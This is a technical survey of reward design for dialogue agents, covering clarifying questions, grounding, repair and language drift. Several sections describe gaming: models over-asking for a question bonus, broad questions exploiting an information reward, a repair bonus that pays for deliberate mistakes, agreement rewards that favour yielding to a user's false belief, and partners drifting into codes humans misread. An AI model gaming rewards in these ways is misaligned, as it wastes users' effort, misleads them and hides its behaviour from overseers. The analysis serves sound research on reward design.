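In the restaurant example, asking beat guessing only when enough users had an unsaid constraint. For a simpler case, suppose a single request's likeliest reading is right with probability *p*. The right result is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and asking a question lowers the reward by 0.1 but reveals the right reading. Guessing earns *p* on average, and asking earns 0.9, so the model should ask at *p* = 0.6 and guess at *p* = 0.95. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for any question, asking earns 1.0, the most a guess can earn. The model then learns to ask in both cases, and this over-asking is the characteristic failure of rewards with a bonus for asking.

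Some questions don't settle anything. If a question does so with probability *q*, and otherwise leaves the model to guess, it is worth asking when

*q* × (1 − *p*) > *c*

where 1 − *p* is the chance that a guess would be wrong and *c* is the cost of the question. At *p* = 0.6, a question that works half of the time is worth 0.2, twice its cost. A vague one that works one time in five is worth only 0.08, so the model should guess instead. Researchers have tried several ways of rewarding questions, and most of them estimate one or two of these three quantities and ignore the rest.

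### Waiting for a better answer

If the reward is the final result minus a penalty for each question, a question raises the reward only when it improves the result by more than the penalty. An early method, STaR-GATE (2024), used the result without the penalty. According to *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), the model holds conversations in which it asks questions, then trains on the ones that ended well. Selecting conversations by success keeps needless questions along with useful ones.

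The larger difficulty is that a model that rarely asks questions has few chances to learn that asking can increase its reward. Li and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate about 1,300 conversations that included clarification, but it asked no questions in testing. With reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer and did not penalize questions, it asked about only 8.7% of ambiguous queries.

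Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, found another reason why the final result provides so little training signal. Early in training, all the rollouts had the same outcome in 31% to 81% of groups, depending on the model and the task, so GRPO had no differences to learn from in those groups. Both problems have led researchers to reward the question itself.

### Paying for questions where something is missing

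If the developer knows which requests are incomplete, the simplest reward pays the model for asking about those. Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite MultiWOZ bookings into about 25,000 dialogues that contain deliberate ambiguities, with marks at the turns where the agent should ask. At such a turn, the model earns

reward = format score + judge's score

The format score is 1 if the model writes its reasoning and then a question, each between the correct markers. An LLM judge scores the question on how relevant, clear and specific it is, how well it connects to the dialogue, and whether it moves the task forward.

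The training data includes an ambiguity label, but the reward doesn't use it. The model is instructed to decide whether a question is necessary, but it can earn the full format score only by writing one. In effect, the reward is the bonus for any question plus a judge's opinion.

In simulated bookings, the trained Qwen2.5 7B model succeeded 46.2% of the time, compared with 25.6% before training, 28.8% after imitation learning and 44.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Conversations shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8, so the model was probably not asking many pointless questions in this test. But DPO reached 45.7% and 5.9 turns by contrasting conversations where the agent asked and succeeded with ones where it didn't ask and failed. The two methods differ by less than the variation between runs, so the contrast between these conversations may matter more than the reward.

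The test was also close to the training conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the dialogues and played the user, and the goals came from the same part of MultiWOZ as the training dialogues. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't penalise unnecessary questions and that other settings could produce long or repetitive ones. Judges that rate superfluous questions highly make this risk worse.

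In *ICPO*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) based the reward on whether a problem was labelled complete or incomplete. They used DeepSeek-V3 to remove one or two conditions from mathematics problems to make them unsolvable, and mixed these with complete problems. On a complete problem, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. On an incomplete one, a judge model classifies the reply, which earns 1 for asking, discussing, hedging or refusing and 0 for attempting an answer.

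This reward doesn't depend on what the model asks. "Could you tell me more?" earns as much as a request for the missing number, and so does "I can't answer that." The reward can also lead the model to treat a hard problem as an incomplete one. Let *u* be the model's estimate of the chance that something is missing and *s* its chance of solving the problem if nothing is. Asking or refusing earns *u* on average, and answering earns (1 − *u*) × *s*. A model that would solve a complete problem 95% of the time earns more by asking or refusing only when *u* is above about 0.49. If it would solve the problem only 20% of the time, the threshold falls to about 0.17, even if the problem is worded just as clearly.

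Wang and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems that a simulated user reveals in pieces, using the set-up of Laban and colleagues.

| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 17.0% | 35.4% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 26.1% | 47.2% |
| ICPO | 32.8% | 55.4% |

The average gain over ordinary reinforcement learning is about 21%. The paper claims 75%, but that figure fits the comparison with the untrained models. Accuracy on complete problems didn't suffer. However, the simulated user in this test supplies the next piece of the problem whatever the model says, so a refusal works as well as a good question. The result is therefore better evidence that models learned to wait for missing information than that they learned to ask for it.

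### What the user's reply changes

Kong and colleagues reward a question without a label, by measuring how much the user's reply changes what the model does next. After the conversation, they take the action that the model took after the reply and calculate its probability twice, once with the reply in the history and once with the words "No information found" in its place:

*r* = (1/*L*) · Σₖ [ln π(*y*ₖ | *h*, *o*) − ln π(*y*ₖ | *h*, ∅)]

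The tokens *y*₁ to *y*_L make up the next action, *h* is the conversation up to and including the question, *o* is the reply and ∅ is the placeholder. Each probability also depends on the earlier tokens of the action.

In the restaurant example, suppose the model asks about diet, the user mentions the coeliac guest, and the model runs a four-token search. Three tokens are as likely without the reply as with it. The fourth, "gluten-free", has a probability of 0.8 with the reply and 0.05 without. The reward for the question is ln(0.8/0.05)/4, or about 0.69. The reward for a repeated question about the party size is almost zero, because the next action is about as likely with or without the answer.

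Kong and colleagues also prove that an agent can't succeed reliably without gaining some minimum of information. If *M* goals are equally likely and the agent must identify the right one with probability 1 − δ, the rewards in a conversation must add up on average to at least

ln *M* − *h*(δ) − δ · ln(*M* − 1)

where *h*(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ). For four goals and 90% success, this is about 0.95. The proof uses an idealised form of the reward, without the placeholder or the division by length. It shows that information is necessary, but a model can collect plenty of it and still fail.

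A broad question can earn a high reward without improving the choice of restaurant. If the model asks what the evening is for and the user says it is her sister's birthday, the model's next message may congratulate the sister. The question then earns a high reward because that message would have been very unlikely without the user's reply.

To limit this, Kong and colleagues add the information reward to the ordinary advantage with a weight that depends on the outcomes in the group:

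weight = β / (1 + e^(σ/*T*))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes, and β and *T* are constants. The weight on information is highest when all rollouts have the same outcome and the outcomes therefore give no guidance. With both constants at 0.5, the weight is 0.25 in that case and about 0.13 when half the rollouts score 1 and half score 0.

One study tested whether broad questions still earn the reward. A question counted as targeted if it asked for a specific detail that the task needs, such as an order number, and as broad if it was an opener such as "Could you tell me more?"

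| | Variable weight | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top-scoring 10% of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Broad questions among the top-scoring 10% of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average information reward, targeted question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average information reward, broad question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

With the fixed weight, the model learned the hack. Broad questions earned more than targeted ones, and conversations grew by about three turns. The variable weight mostly prevented this, although broad questions still earned more than half as much as targeted ones. The test would count a second request for the same order number as targeted, so it doesn't measure every kind of over-asking.

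A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with InfoPO solved 42.6% of the collaborative programming tasks in ColBench, compared with 35.2% for the best of three other reinforcement learning methods. On the customer-service tasks in tau2-bench, its advantage was at most 1.3 percentage points. When Kong and colleagues removed the task reward and kept only the information reward, a smaller Qwen3 model did slightly worse on average than before training.

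### Does the reply point to the right answer?

CIGAsk, the method that Li and colleagues propose, ties information to the correct answer. It compares how likely a frozen copy of the model finds that answer with and without the user's reply:

IG = ln P(*correct answer* | history with the reply) − ln P(*correct answer* | history without it)

Li and colleagues limit IG to the range from −0.5 to 2, then reward the model with 0.3 × IG for the question. A reply that changes the conversation but not the answer, such as the sister's birthday, should earn the model nothing. The drawback is that the developer needs a correct answer for every training conversation.

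A second term depends on whether the query is labeled ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 if it asks at least one clarifying question about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 if it answers an ambiguous query without asking or asks about a clear one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear query directly. The last term is a score from 0 to 1 for the word overlap between the final answer and the correct one.

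In one example, a user looks at a company's accounts for 2018 and 2019 and asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" without naming the year. She means the end of 2019, and the answer is 73,260. An untrained model asks "Could you provide more context?" The user repeats her query, and the model gives the wrong figure. The trained model asks which period she means and then answers correctly.

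Suppose the frozen copy gives 73,260 a probability of 0.4 before the user names the year and 0.9 afterwards. IG is then ln(0.9/0.4), or 0.81, which is worth 0.24. The possible openings earn:

| What the model does | Answer | Information | Ambiguity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the period, answers correctly | 1 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 1.54 |
| Guesses the right year | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.70 |
| Asks for more context, answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
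| Guesses wrongly | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.30 |

The good question scores highest by a wide margin. But the useless question scores 0.6 more than the wrong guess, even though the user spent time on it and got the same result. Training standardises the information term separately from the other two, so these totals show only the order of preference.

Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with each term removed in turn and tested it on 1,952 queries about financial tables and text. GPT-4o played the user.

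| Reward | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With the ambiguity term | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| With both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The ambiguity term gets the model to ask clarifying questions, and information gain improves the answers that follow. Together they also make it ask questions in response to a quarter of clear queries, despite the penalty. Only 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so if the test set has the same mix, about 61% of the conversations in which the model asks a question didn't need one. CollabLLM lost accuracy on clear questions in a similar way.

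Whether this is over-asking depends on how much each question burdens the user. Compared with rewarding information gain alone, the full reward raises the answer score by 0.059 and leads the model to ask in about 30 more of every 100 conversations. If it asks once in each, the extra questions are worthwhile as long as the burden of each is less than about 0.2, or a fifth of a correct answer. That is probably true of a question the user can answer by naming a year, but less obviously true of one that sends them to look through old emails.

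How often a model over-asks depends on more than the reward. When Li and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 9B with the same recipe, it asked a clarifying question for 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones. All of these figures come from single training runs, so some of the difference between the models could be due to chance.

Using a frozen copy to calculate information gain appears to matter. When the model in training calculated its own, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous queries. Kong and colleagues do use the model in training, although they measure its next action and not the correct answer. CIGAsk also depends on the simulated user giving sensible replies. With a small Qwen model as the user, the answer score fell to 0.677. That simulator's reply matched the user's intention in only one of the eight conversations checked,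 so good questions often received no reward.

### Questions that the user can answer

Asking for the right information doesn't help if the user doesn't have it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this with bug reports, which often leave out what a programmer would need. When they removed information from real reports, the share of bugs that a coding agent could fix fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They estimated that error messages and other descriptions of the failure contributed most to success, followed by guidance on how to write the fix, though the margins of error overlapped.

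Their model, CLARITI, has 8 billion parameters and writes one set of questions before the agent starts work. Its reward is the average of four scores:

1. Non-redundancy, the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer.
2. Diversity, the share that are neither generic nor repetitive.
3. Answerability, the share whose answers appear in the full report, which stands in for what a user would know.
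4. Relevance, the average weight of the information requested, with 0.34 for error information and 0.065 for links to outside sources.

The judge scores a set of questions in stages, and the set must pass each stage to reach the next. A set with too many redundant questions earns zero without further scoring. Without this rule, the model could score well by asking for things the user has already said, which are always easy to answer.

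Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave the answers to the same programming agent and tested it on 250 incomplete reports.

| Who asks | Repaired | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Their repair totals differed by three reports, too few to show that CLARITI did better. Error information was the subject of 26.4% of CLARITI's questions, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. On one report where both GPT-5 models asked only redundant or unanswerable questions, CLARITI asked none. The relevance weights came from the same collection of faults as the test, which may have helped CLARITI a little.

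The reward partly discourages asking too many questions. All four scores are shares or averages, so one good question scores as high as three, and adding a weak one lowers the total. For the same reason, the model gets no extra reward for finding a second gap in the report.

Answerability may be less important than the paper suggests. Without the answerability score, the repair rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, and a version trained by imitation alone had a repair rate of just 24.2% even though 38.2% of its questions were answerable, so something else must account for most of the drop. Even CLARITI has much room for improvement, since most of its questions asked for things that the user had already said or that the full report didn't contain.

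Using the result of the actual repair as the reward would avoid these substitutes. Vijayvargiya and colleagues rejected that option because scoring each set of questions would require a complete repair attempt of up to 30 steps.

### When missing information doesn't matter

The designs treat a needless question very differently:

| Design | What a needless question does to the reward |
|---|---|
| SpeakRL | Earns the format score and whatever the judge gives it |
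| ICPO | Earns 0 on a complete problem, the same as a wrong answer |
| InfoPO | Earns little if the reply changes nothing, with no fixed penalty |
| CIGAsk | Costs 0.3 if the query has the label "clear" |
| CLARITI | Lowers the score if it is redundant, generic or unanswerable |

Only CIGAsk and CLARITI penalise unnecessary questions directly. ICPO and InfoPO instead withhold a reward, which still discourages a question when other replies in the same group get a higher reward. On an ambiguous query, CIGAsk gives the same bonus for one question as for three, so it doesn't penalise a useless second or third question.

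A deeper problem with ambiguity labels is that a request can lack information the model doesn't need. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for this by removing details from long office, programming and tool-use tasks and having agents attempt each version several times without help. They classed the missing detail as critical if the agents always failed, and as "benign" if the agents reliably succeeded, because they could work it out for themselves. Of the 285 versions in the final test, 121 were critical, 94 gave mixed results and 70 were benign.

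These trials directly estimate *p* from the opening example. A benign version has a *p* close to 1 even if it looks incomplete, so any question about it is over-asking, though a label based on the wording would mark it as needing a question. The classification applies only to the agents that made the attempts, and a stronger agent might need to ask less often.

Pu and colleagues then let the agents question a simulated user, who would supply only the missing details. On tool-use tasks with two details removed, this raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate by 41.9 points to 80.6%, and GPT-5.2's by 37.1 points to 77.4%. Based partly on how much performance improved per question, they conclude that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models too few.

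Gain per question is a useful diagnostic but would be a poor reward. If one agent asks one question per task and gains 30 points, while another asks two and gains 40, the first has the higher gain per question (30 against 20). But with a penalty of 5 points per question, the second has the higher net gain (30 against 25). Training on gain per question would teach a model to ask only where the benefit is greatest and to guess everywhere else. Subtracting a penalty for each question avoids this, but Pu and colleagues leave combining gains and penalties to future work.

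## Can shared understanding and repair be rewarded directly?

The rewards for clarifying questions depend on whether the information gained improves the answer. A designer might instead reward shared understanding directly, by counting grounding acts or checking whether the partners end up with the same beliefs or recover from misunderstandings. In the restaurant example, the assistant could earn all three rewards and still send the coeliac guest to the wrong restaurant. It could repeat "a table for four on Friday" back to the user, agree with the user that the kitchen cooks without gluten, and correct a booking for the wrong Friday.

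### Counting grounding acts

In the benchmark by Poelitz and colleagues, a helper sees a target pattern of four pieces and tells a worker how to build it. The worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and can't see the target. Forty people each solved a practice puzzle and four more with GPT-4.1, half of them as helper and half as worker. In half the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's progress. The same four pieces recur in every puzzle, so the partners can settle on short names for them.

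The researchers checked whether the finished pattern matched the target exactly, counted words and messages, and recorded which phrases both partners used for a piece. GPT-5.2 labelled each message as a presentation, a clarification, a repair or an acceptance.

Pairs solved more puzzles when the helper could see the worker's progress. Without that view, pairs needed more grounding but did less of it. They made fewer clarifications and repairs, and most messages just accepted what the partner had said. A reward for acknowledgements would therefore have favoured pairs without the view, who made more errors. A reward for clarifications and repairs would have favoured pairs with the view, who did better, but they probably repaired more because they could see their mistakes.

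Word counts are just as hard to interpret. Human helpers who could see the board used fewer words from one puzzle to the next, as people do when they build common ground. GPT-4.1 also used fewer words as a helper, but only when it couldn't see the board. Poelitz and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of grounding. When one worker asked "is that right?", the model replied that it couldn't see the worker's progress and moved on to the next piece.

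A successful repair may not last. One person told GPT-4.1 to place a piece and then rotate it by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle the model placed the same piece without rotating it, and the person had to repeat the correction. A count of repairs would include both, although the second was needed only because the model had not retained the first.

Partners' vocabularies can also converge without equal effort. Some people adopted the model's identification numbers, such as "ID16", while the model kept adding its own long descriptions. Two models trained together can even develop private codes. The study is small and GPT-4.1 is no longer a current model, but exact matches with the target are still a better measure than any of these counts, because a pair can't produce them just by sounding cooperative.

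### Agreement and giving way

Rewarding shared belief can train an assistant to accept a user's mistake. Suppose a user thinks a restaurant cooks without gluten, the assistant has read a menu that shows otherwise, and the reward is 1 when they agree. The assistant earns the same reward whether it persuades the user or gives in. Giving in takes one message and no evidence, so training is likely to favour it. The designer could reward agreement only when the shared belief is true, but would then need to know whether it is.

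Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025), in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, take the opposite approach and train an agent to interrupt a group that disagrees. In what they call a frictive state, collaborators hold contradictory beliefs about something relevant to the task, with one believing *p* and another seeing evidence against it. Some of these conflicts don't affect the result, but in a *functionally* frictive state, the conflict blocks progress or creates a significant risk of failure. A friction intervention prompts the collaborators to re-examine their evidence, and it need not contradict either side.

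One of their tasks uses four cards, such as D, A, 4 and 7, with a letter on one side and a number on the other. A group must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7. A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but no letter behind the 4 could break it. People often choose the 4 anyway. In an example from the conference abstract *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2026), the agent asks whether checking the 4 reveals anything crucial about vowels, and the group works out the rest.

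The training objective has two players:

min over π_φ, max over π_f of E[P(*f* ≻ φ | *x*) − β · KL(π_f ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π_φ ‖ π_ref)]

Here *x* is the dialogue so far, φ is a written description of the conflict, and *f* is the intervention. P(*f* ≻ φ | *x*) is the probability that an expert would prefer the intervention to leaving the conflict alone. The policy π_f writes interventions that raise this probability, and π_φ writes descriptions that make that harder. KL measures how far each policy has moved from a reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement.

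In practice, Nath and colleagues train a single model on pairs of interventions, one better than the other. A later version of the loss is

loss = (1/(2β) − (Δ*R* + Δ*R*′))²

Δ*R* measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the better intervention relative to the worse one when the model reads the description of the conflict. Δ*R*′ is the same quantity when the model reads only the dialogue. If β is 0.5, the target for their sum is 1. At Δ*R* = 0.5 and Δ*R*′ = 0.2, the sum is 0.7 and the loss is 0.09, so training widens the gap between the two interventions. If the sum exceeds 1, training narrows the gap.

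Neither formula contains a term for agreement. GPT-4o generated the training pairs because real groups provide too few examples, with only about 3.5 probing interventions per group in the card-task recordings. In the later version of the pipeline, GPT-4o played both the agent and the group, wrote several interventions for each conflict, and scored them from 1 to 10 by their effect on progress towards a solution. The model therefore learns from GPT-4o's scores for task progress, and the researchers measure common ground only afterwards.

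### When the group changes what the agent meant

An intervention works only through the people who hear it, and they may misread it, resist it or ignore it. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, describe this with a modified-action Markov decision process. In the ordinary process, the action that an agent chooses is the one that takes effect. In the modified version, the collaborators can change it first:

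P_A(*a* | *s*) = Σ π_I(*a*′ | *s*) · π_C(*a* | *s*, *a*′)

where the sum runs over all actions *a*′. In state *s* the agent chooses *a*′ with probability π_I, and the collaborators turn it into *a* with probability π_C. If the agent suggests turning over the 7 without saying that the 4 should stay as it is, the group may turn over A, 4 and 7, which is one card too many.

An agent that ignores how the group will react can choose the less effective intervention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that telling the group the answer always solves the task if they accept it, but they accept it only 40% of the time. Asking a question leads them to the answer 80% of the time if they consider it, and they consider it 70% of the time. The question therefore succeeds in 56% of cases and telling them the answer succeeds in 40%, but an agent that ignored the group's reaction would tell them the answer because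 it would compare 100% with 80%.

Nath and colleagues prove that policies trained with DPO, or a related method called IPO, are optimal only if nobody modifies their actions, but they don't prove that the friction method is optimal when somebody does. The friction method's loss also has no term for the group's reaction, and without Δ*R*′ the method is the same as IPO trained with the description of the conflict. A model could also learn how partners reinterpret its actions within the ordinary process if partners respond during training, as they do in the online version of CollabLLM. The case for friction training therefore depends on the experiments.

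The researchers trained Llama 3 8B as the intervening agent in six ways and ran 50 dialogues of ten turns for each task. In the second task, three collaborators work out the weights of five blocks. Each task had a standard condition and a "resistant" one, in which the collaborators were instructed to acknowledge the agent's intervention but not act on it. GPT-4o extracted the propositions the group agreed on. For the blocks task, the common-ground score is the number of these propositions, reduced for errors.

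| Training of the agent | Cards: correct solutions | Cards: resistant group | Blocks: common ground | Blocks: resistant group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of single interventions | 35.5% | 28.3% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Imitation of whole dialogues | 36.9% | 47.4% | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| PPO | 40.9% | 38.2% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| IPO | 35.2% | 39.1% | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Friction method | 48.5% | 52.6% | 4.6 | 7.8 |

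In the standard condition of the card task, a reward for agreement alone would have selected the agent that imitated whole dialogues. Groups working with it agreed on 21.0% of the possible propositions, compared with 20.1% for groups with the friction agent, but they reached the right solution much less often. In the standard block task, groups with the DPO agent agreed on more propositions than groups with the friction agent (5.7 against 5.1), but their error rate was more than twice as high (16.6% against 7.1%). Even after the reduction for errors, DPO and imitation of whole dialogues scored slightly above the friction method, which had a clear lead on this task only with resistant groups.

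That lead is odd, because groups told to disregard the friction agent built much more common ground than groups free to follow it. Nath and colleagues suggest that resistant collaborators kept restating and refining the same claims. If so, GPT-4o may have counted "purple is heavier than green" and "purple is between 20 and 50 grams" as two gains when the group was only talking more. A comparison with groups that had no intervening agent would help show how much the interventions contributed.

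The card results are also less certain than they look. The reported standard error for correct solutions is about one percentage point, which would require roughly 2,500 independent yes-or-no results. But there were only 50 dialogues, and answers within a dialogue depend on each other. If each dialogue counted once, the standard error would be about seven points, as large as the friction agent's lead over DPO in the standard condition.

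Nearly all of the evidence comes from language models playing the collaborators. The model was GPT-4o-mini (GPT-4o, according to the 2026 abstract), and GPT-4o wrote the training interventions and extracted the results. Two students compared 50 pairs of these interventions from each task, and agreed with each other closely on the card task and moderately on the block task. In the earlier study, Nath and colleagues also tested interventions on transcripts of real groups. GPT-4o preferred the friction agent's interventions to those of an imitation-trained model in 90.9% of cases, compared with 89.0% for DPO's. But no real group heard the interventions in either study. The researchers also warn that too much friction could halt a collaboration.

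Nath (2026) concludes in his dissertation, *The Generative Friction Trilogy*, that even optimal interventions fail when collaborators don't respond appropriately. In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) therefore train the collaborator instead. They add a penalty to the task reward to make the collaborator respond to an intervention's effect on the task rather than to incidental features, so that it accepts helpful suggestions and resists misleading ones. According to the dissertation, groups of these collaborators converged better on common ground without any explicit training signal for the team. This is some evidence that designers can get more agreement by rewarding good reasons for agreeing than by rewarding agreement itself.

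### Training a record of what was agreed

In a long collaboration, partners also have to remember what they established earlier. *Frame of Reference* (Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 questions about recorded conversations between people. In some recordings, two players describe rooms to find each other, and in the rest they look for differences between two similar pictures. The questions identify things by their relations, such as "the sofa in the TV room" when several rooms have sofas. A model must also keep track of who saw what. If one player asks whether the other's bathroom has a pink towel, both can later refer to the bathroom with the pink towel that the first player saw.

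People answered 87.5% of the questions correctly in a validation study. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over all eight groups of questions and scored by an LLM judge, were much lower:

| What the model reads | Training or prompt | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The whole dialogue | Standard | 32.0% |
| The whole dialogue | Examples and guidance in the prompt | 49.0% |
| The whole dialogue | Reinforcement learning on answers | 50.5% |
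| A structured record | Standard | 23.5% |
| A structured record | Reinforcement learning on the record | 16.5% |
| A record in any format | Reinforcement learning on the record | 3.8% |

Reinforcement learning helped when it rewarded correct answers to about 600 synthetic questions, and the gain carried over to the picture conversations, which differed from the training data. But better prompting achieved nearly as much, with a difference of six questions out of 400.

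Rewarding the record made things worse. In Mohapatra and colleagues' experiment, one model wrote the record, later stages searched it and answered a question, and that model earned a reward if the answer was correct. Poor records earned rewards when the later stages answered correctly anyway, while good records went unrewarded when the later stages misused them. Without a fixed format, the model wrote generic summaries that left out the relations needed to answer the questions.

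Random errors of this kind should mostly average out over enough dialogues. A fall below the starting point suggests that the later stages also systematically favoured the wrong records, or that there was too little training data. A program generated the rooms and events in the training dialogues, so a designer could check each entry in the record against what the script had the speakers tell each other. This would reward the writer for its own work, but it would only be possible in dialogues where somebody already knows what the partners established.

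### Learning from a correction

Repair is a clearer event to score, because the conversation contains both an error and an attempt to fix it. Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024), in *Repairs in a Block World*, collected 795 dialogues in which people told a simulated robot to move one of ten identical-looking blocks. If the robot pointed to the wrong block or position, the person corrected it, often with something as short as "the right one!" The robot then had to combine the original instruction, its own mistake and the correction.

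Human participants who took the robot's place chose the right block 68% of the time from the instruction alone and 75% after a correction. Two small vision-language models did worse, partly because of how they were trained. They learned by imitation, without any reward, and standard training teaches a model to predict every token in the dialogue, including the robot's wrong first response. When Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues trained the models only on the final response, accuracy after a correction rose from 26% to 47% for one model and from 44% to 54% for the other. The change did not clearly help the models decide where to put the block.

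These models are old, but the experiment shows why it matters which part of a repair earns credit. A model should learn to respond to a correction without learning to make the mistake being corrected.

### A bonus for repairs pays for mistakes

A reward that counts repairs credits the whole repair sequence. Suppose a system earns 1 for booking the right table, loses 0.1 for each exchange after the first, and gains 0.2 for each successful repair. The user has asked for a table on Friday and given all the other details.

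| What happens | Final booking and exchanges | With a repair bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant books the right table | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| It proposes Saturday, the user corrects it, and it books the right table | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| It makes two such mistakes, and the user corrects both | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| It books Saturday, and the user doesn't notice | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus, the model gets more reward if it first misunderstands the user and then repairs the mistake, and more still if it does this twice. It can learn to do this without planning to, because if some early conversations contain repaired mistakes, training makes the replies in them more likely, including the mistaken ones.

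One mistake earns 1.1 if the user catches it and 0 otherwise, so it earns more on average than the correct booking only when users catch it more than about 91% of the time. The bonus therefore favours obvious mistakes, such as proposing Saturday to a user who has just typed "Friday". A model might also apologise for an error it never made, and a judge that labels messages one at a time could count the apology as a repair.

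Scoring only the final booking and the number of exchanges, as in the middle column, removes the incentive to make mistakes in order to repair them. A repaired mistake then scores 0.9, less than the 1.0 for getting the booking right at once. The model still has an incentive to repair any mistake it does make, because doing so raises the reward from 0 to 0.9. The final booking is the same either way, so only the penalty for extra exchanges makes a repaired mistake score lower. If the mistake also costs the user a deposit, the designer has to subtract that as well.

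A designer can score each turn without encouraging the model to make mistakes just to repair them, by adding reward when the booking becomes right and subtracting the same amount when it becomes wrong. The penalty for a mistake then cancels the reward for repairing it, as in Zeng and colleagues' measure of progress towards a target database. If the designer leaves out the penalty, the model can gain reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing the booking.

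The final state should also include what the user believes, because Cao and colleagues found that the database can be correct even when the agent has told the user something false. A simulated user could answer a few questions after the conversation, scored on whether the answers are true, not on whether the assistant agrees with them. Answering takes effort for real users, so developers could quiz only a sample of them and ask only about details that would change what they do next.

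## Can partners succeed while drifting away from ordinary language?

Quizzing a simulated user can show whether the two partners understand each other, but a person might still misunderstand them both. If developers train both partners together and reward only success, any code that both partners understand earns the full reward. Language drift is the loss of ordinary grammar or word meaning under such training.

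Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analyse a small game in which partners can succeed without using words in their ordinary sense. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". An executor, who can't see the shape, pushes a button. Red is correct for the triangle and blue for the square, and the reward depends only on the shape and the button. If both partners swap the meanings of "push red" and "push blue", they win every time, but a person who replaced the executor and took the messages literally would always push the wrong button.

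Let *s* be the probability that the instructor uses the right words in the ordinary sense, and *e* the probability that the executor follows them in that sense. The pair succeeds if both use the ordinary meanings or both reverse them:

P(success) = *s* × *e* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*)

The partners' success rate is 1 when *s* and *e* are both 1, and also when both are 0, because the instructor and executor then reverse the words' meanings in the same way. Jacob and colleagues prove that training ends in this reversed code whenever *s* + *e* starts below 1. Suppose an executor trained on human examples follows instructions correctly 70% of the time (*e* = 0.7), but a new instructor picks the right words only 20% of the time (*s* = 0.2). They succeed in 38% of games at first. The executor gains more by reversing its responses than the instructor gains by correcting its words, so they end up with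 swapped meanings and a perfect score.

A simulated user trained alongside a restaurant-booking assistant could say "Friday" when its goal is Saturday, and the assistant could book Saturday. The database check would pass because the booking matches the goal. Tseng and colleagues trained a booking system and its simulator together. A fixed simulator can't learn new meanings, but the assistant can still overfit to its habits.

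### From invented codes to altered English

In 2017, Kottur and colleagues found that the codes agents invent do not combine parts into meanings the way natural language does. The same year, Lewis and colleagues showed that even negotiating agents trained on human dialogue drifted quickly from ordinary language once they were rewarded for success, as Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) recount in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*.

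Lee and colleagues designed a game that let them measure the drift. One model translates a French image caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. Both start as ordinary translators. They then train together, and the first model's reward is the probability that the second assigns to the correct German sentence. The reward does not depend on whether the English is correct.

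German BLEU rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while English BLEU fell from 27.2 to 12.4. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the English text began "a old teaching black watching on the table", but the German text correctly described an older man in black looking at the table. One model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions, although no training text linked the two words.

Most of the improvement did not depend on the drift. When Lee and colleagues kept the first translator fixed and trained only the second, they still got about three quarters of the improvement, with German BLEU reaching 22.4.

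### What a human listener reveals

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) distinguish three kinds of drift. In structural drift, the language loses its fluency or grammar, as in "it is camping camping". In semantic drift, words stop matching what they describe, as when a speaker uses "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the trained partner interprets a message differently than a person would, even if the message is fluent and true.

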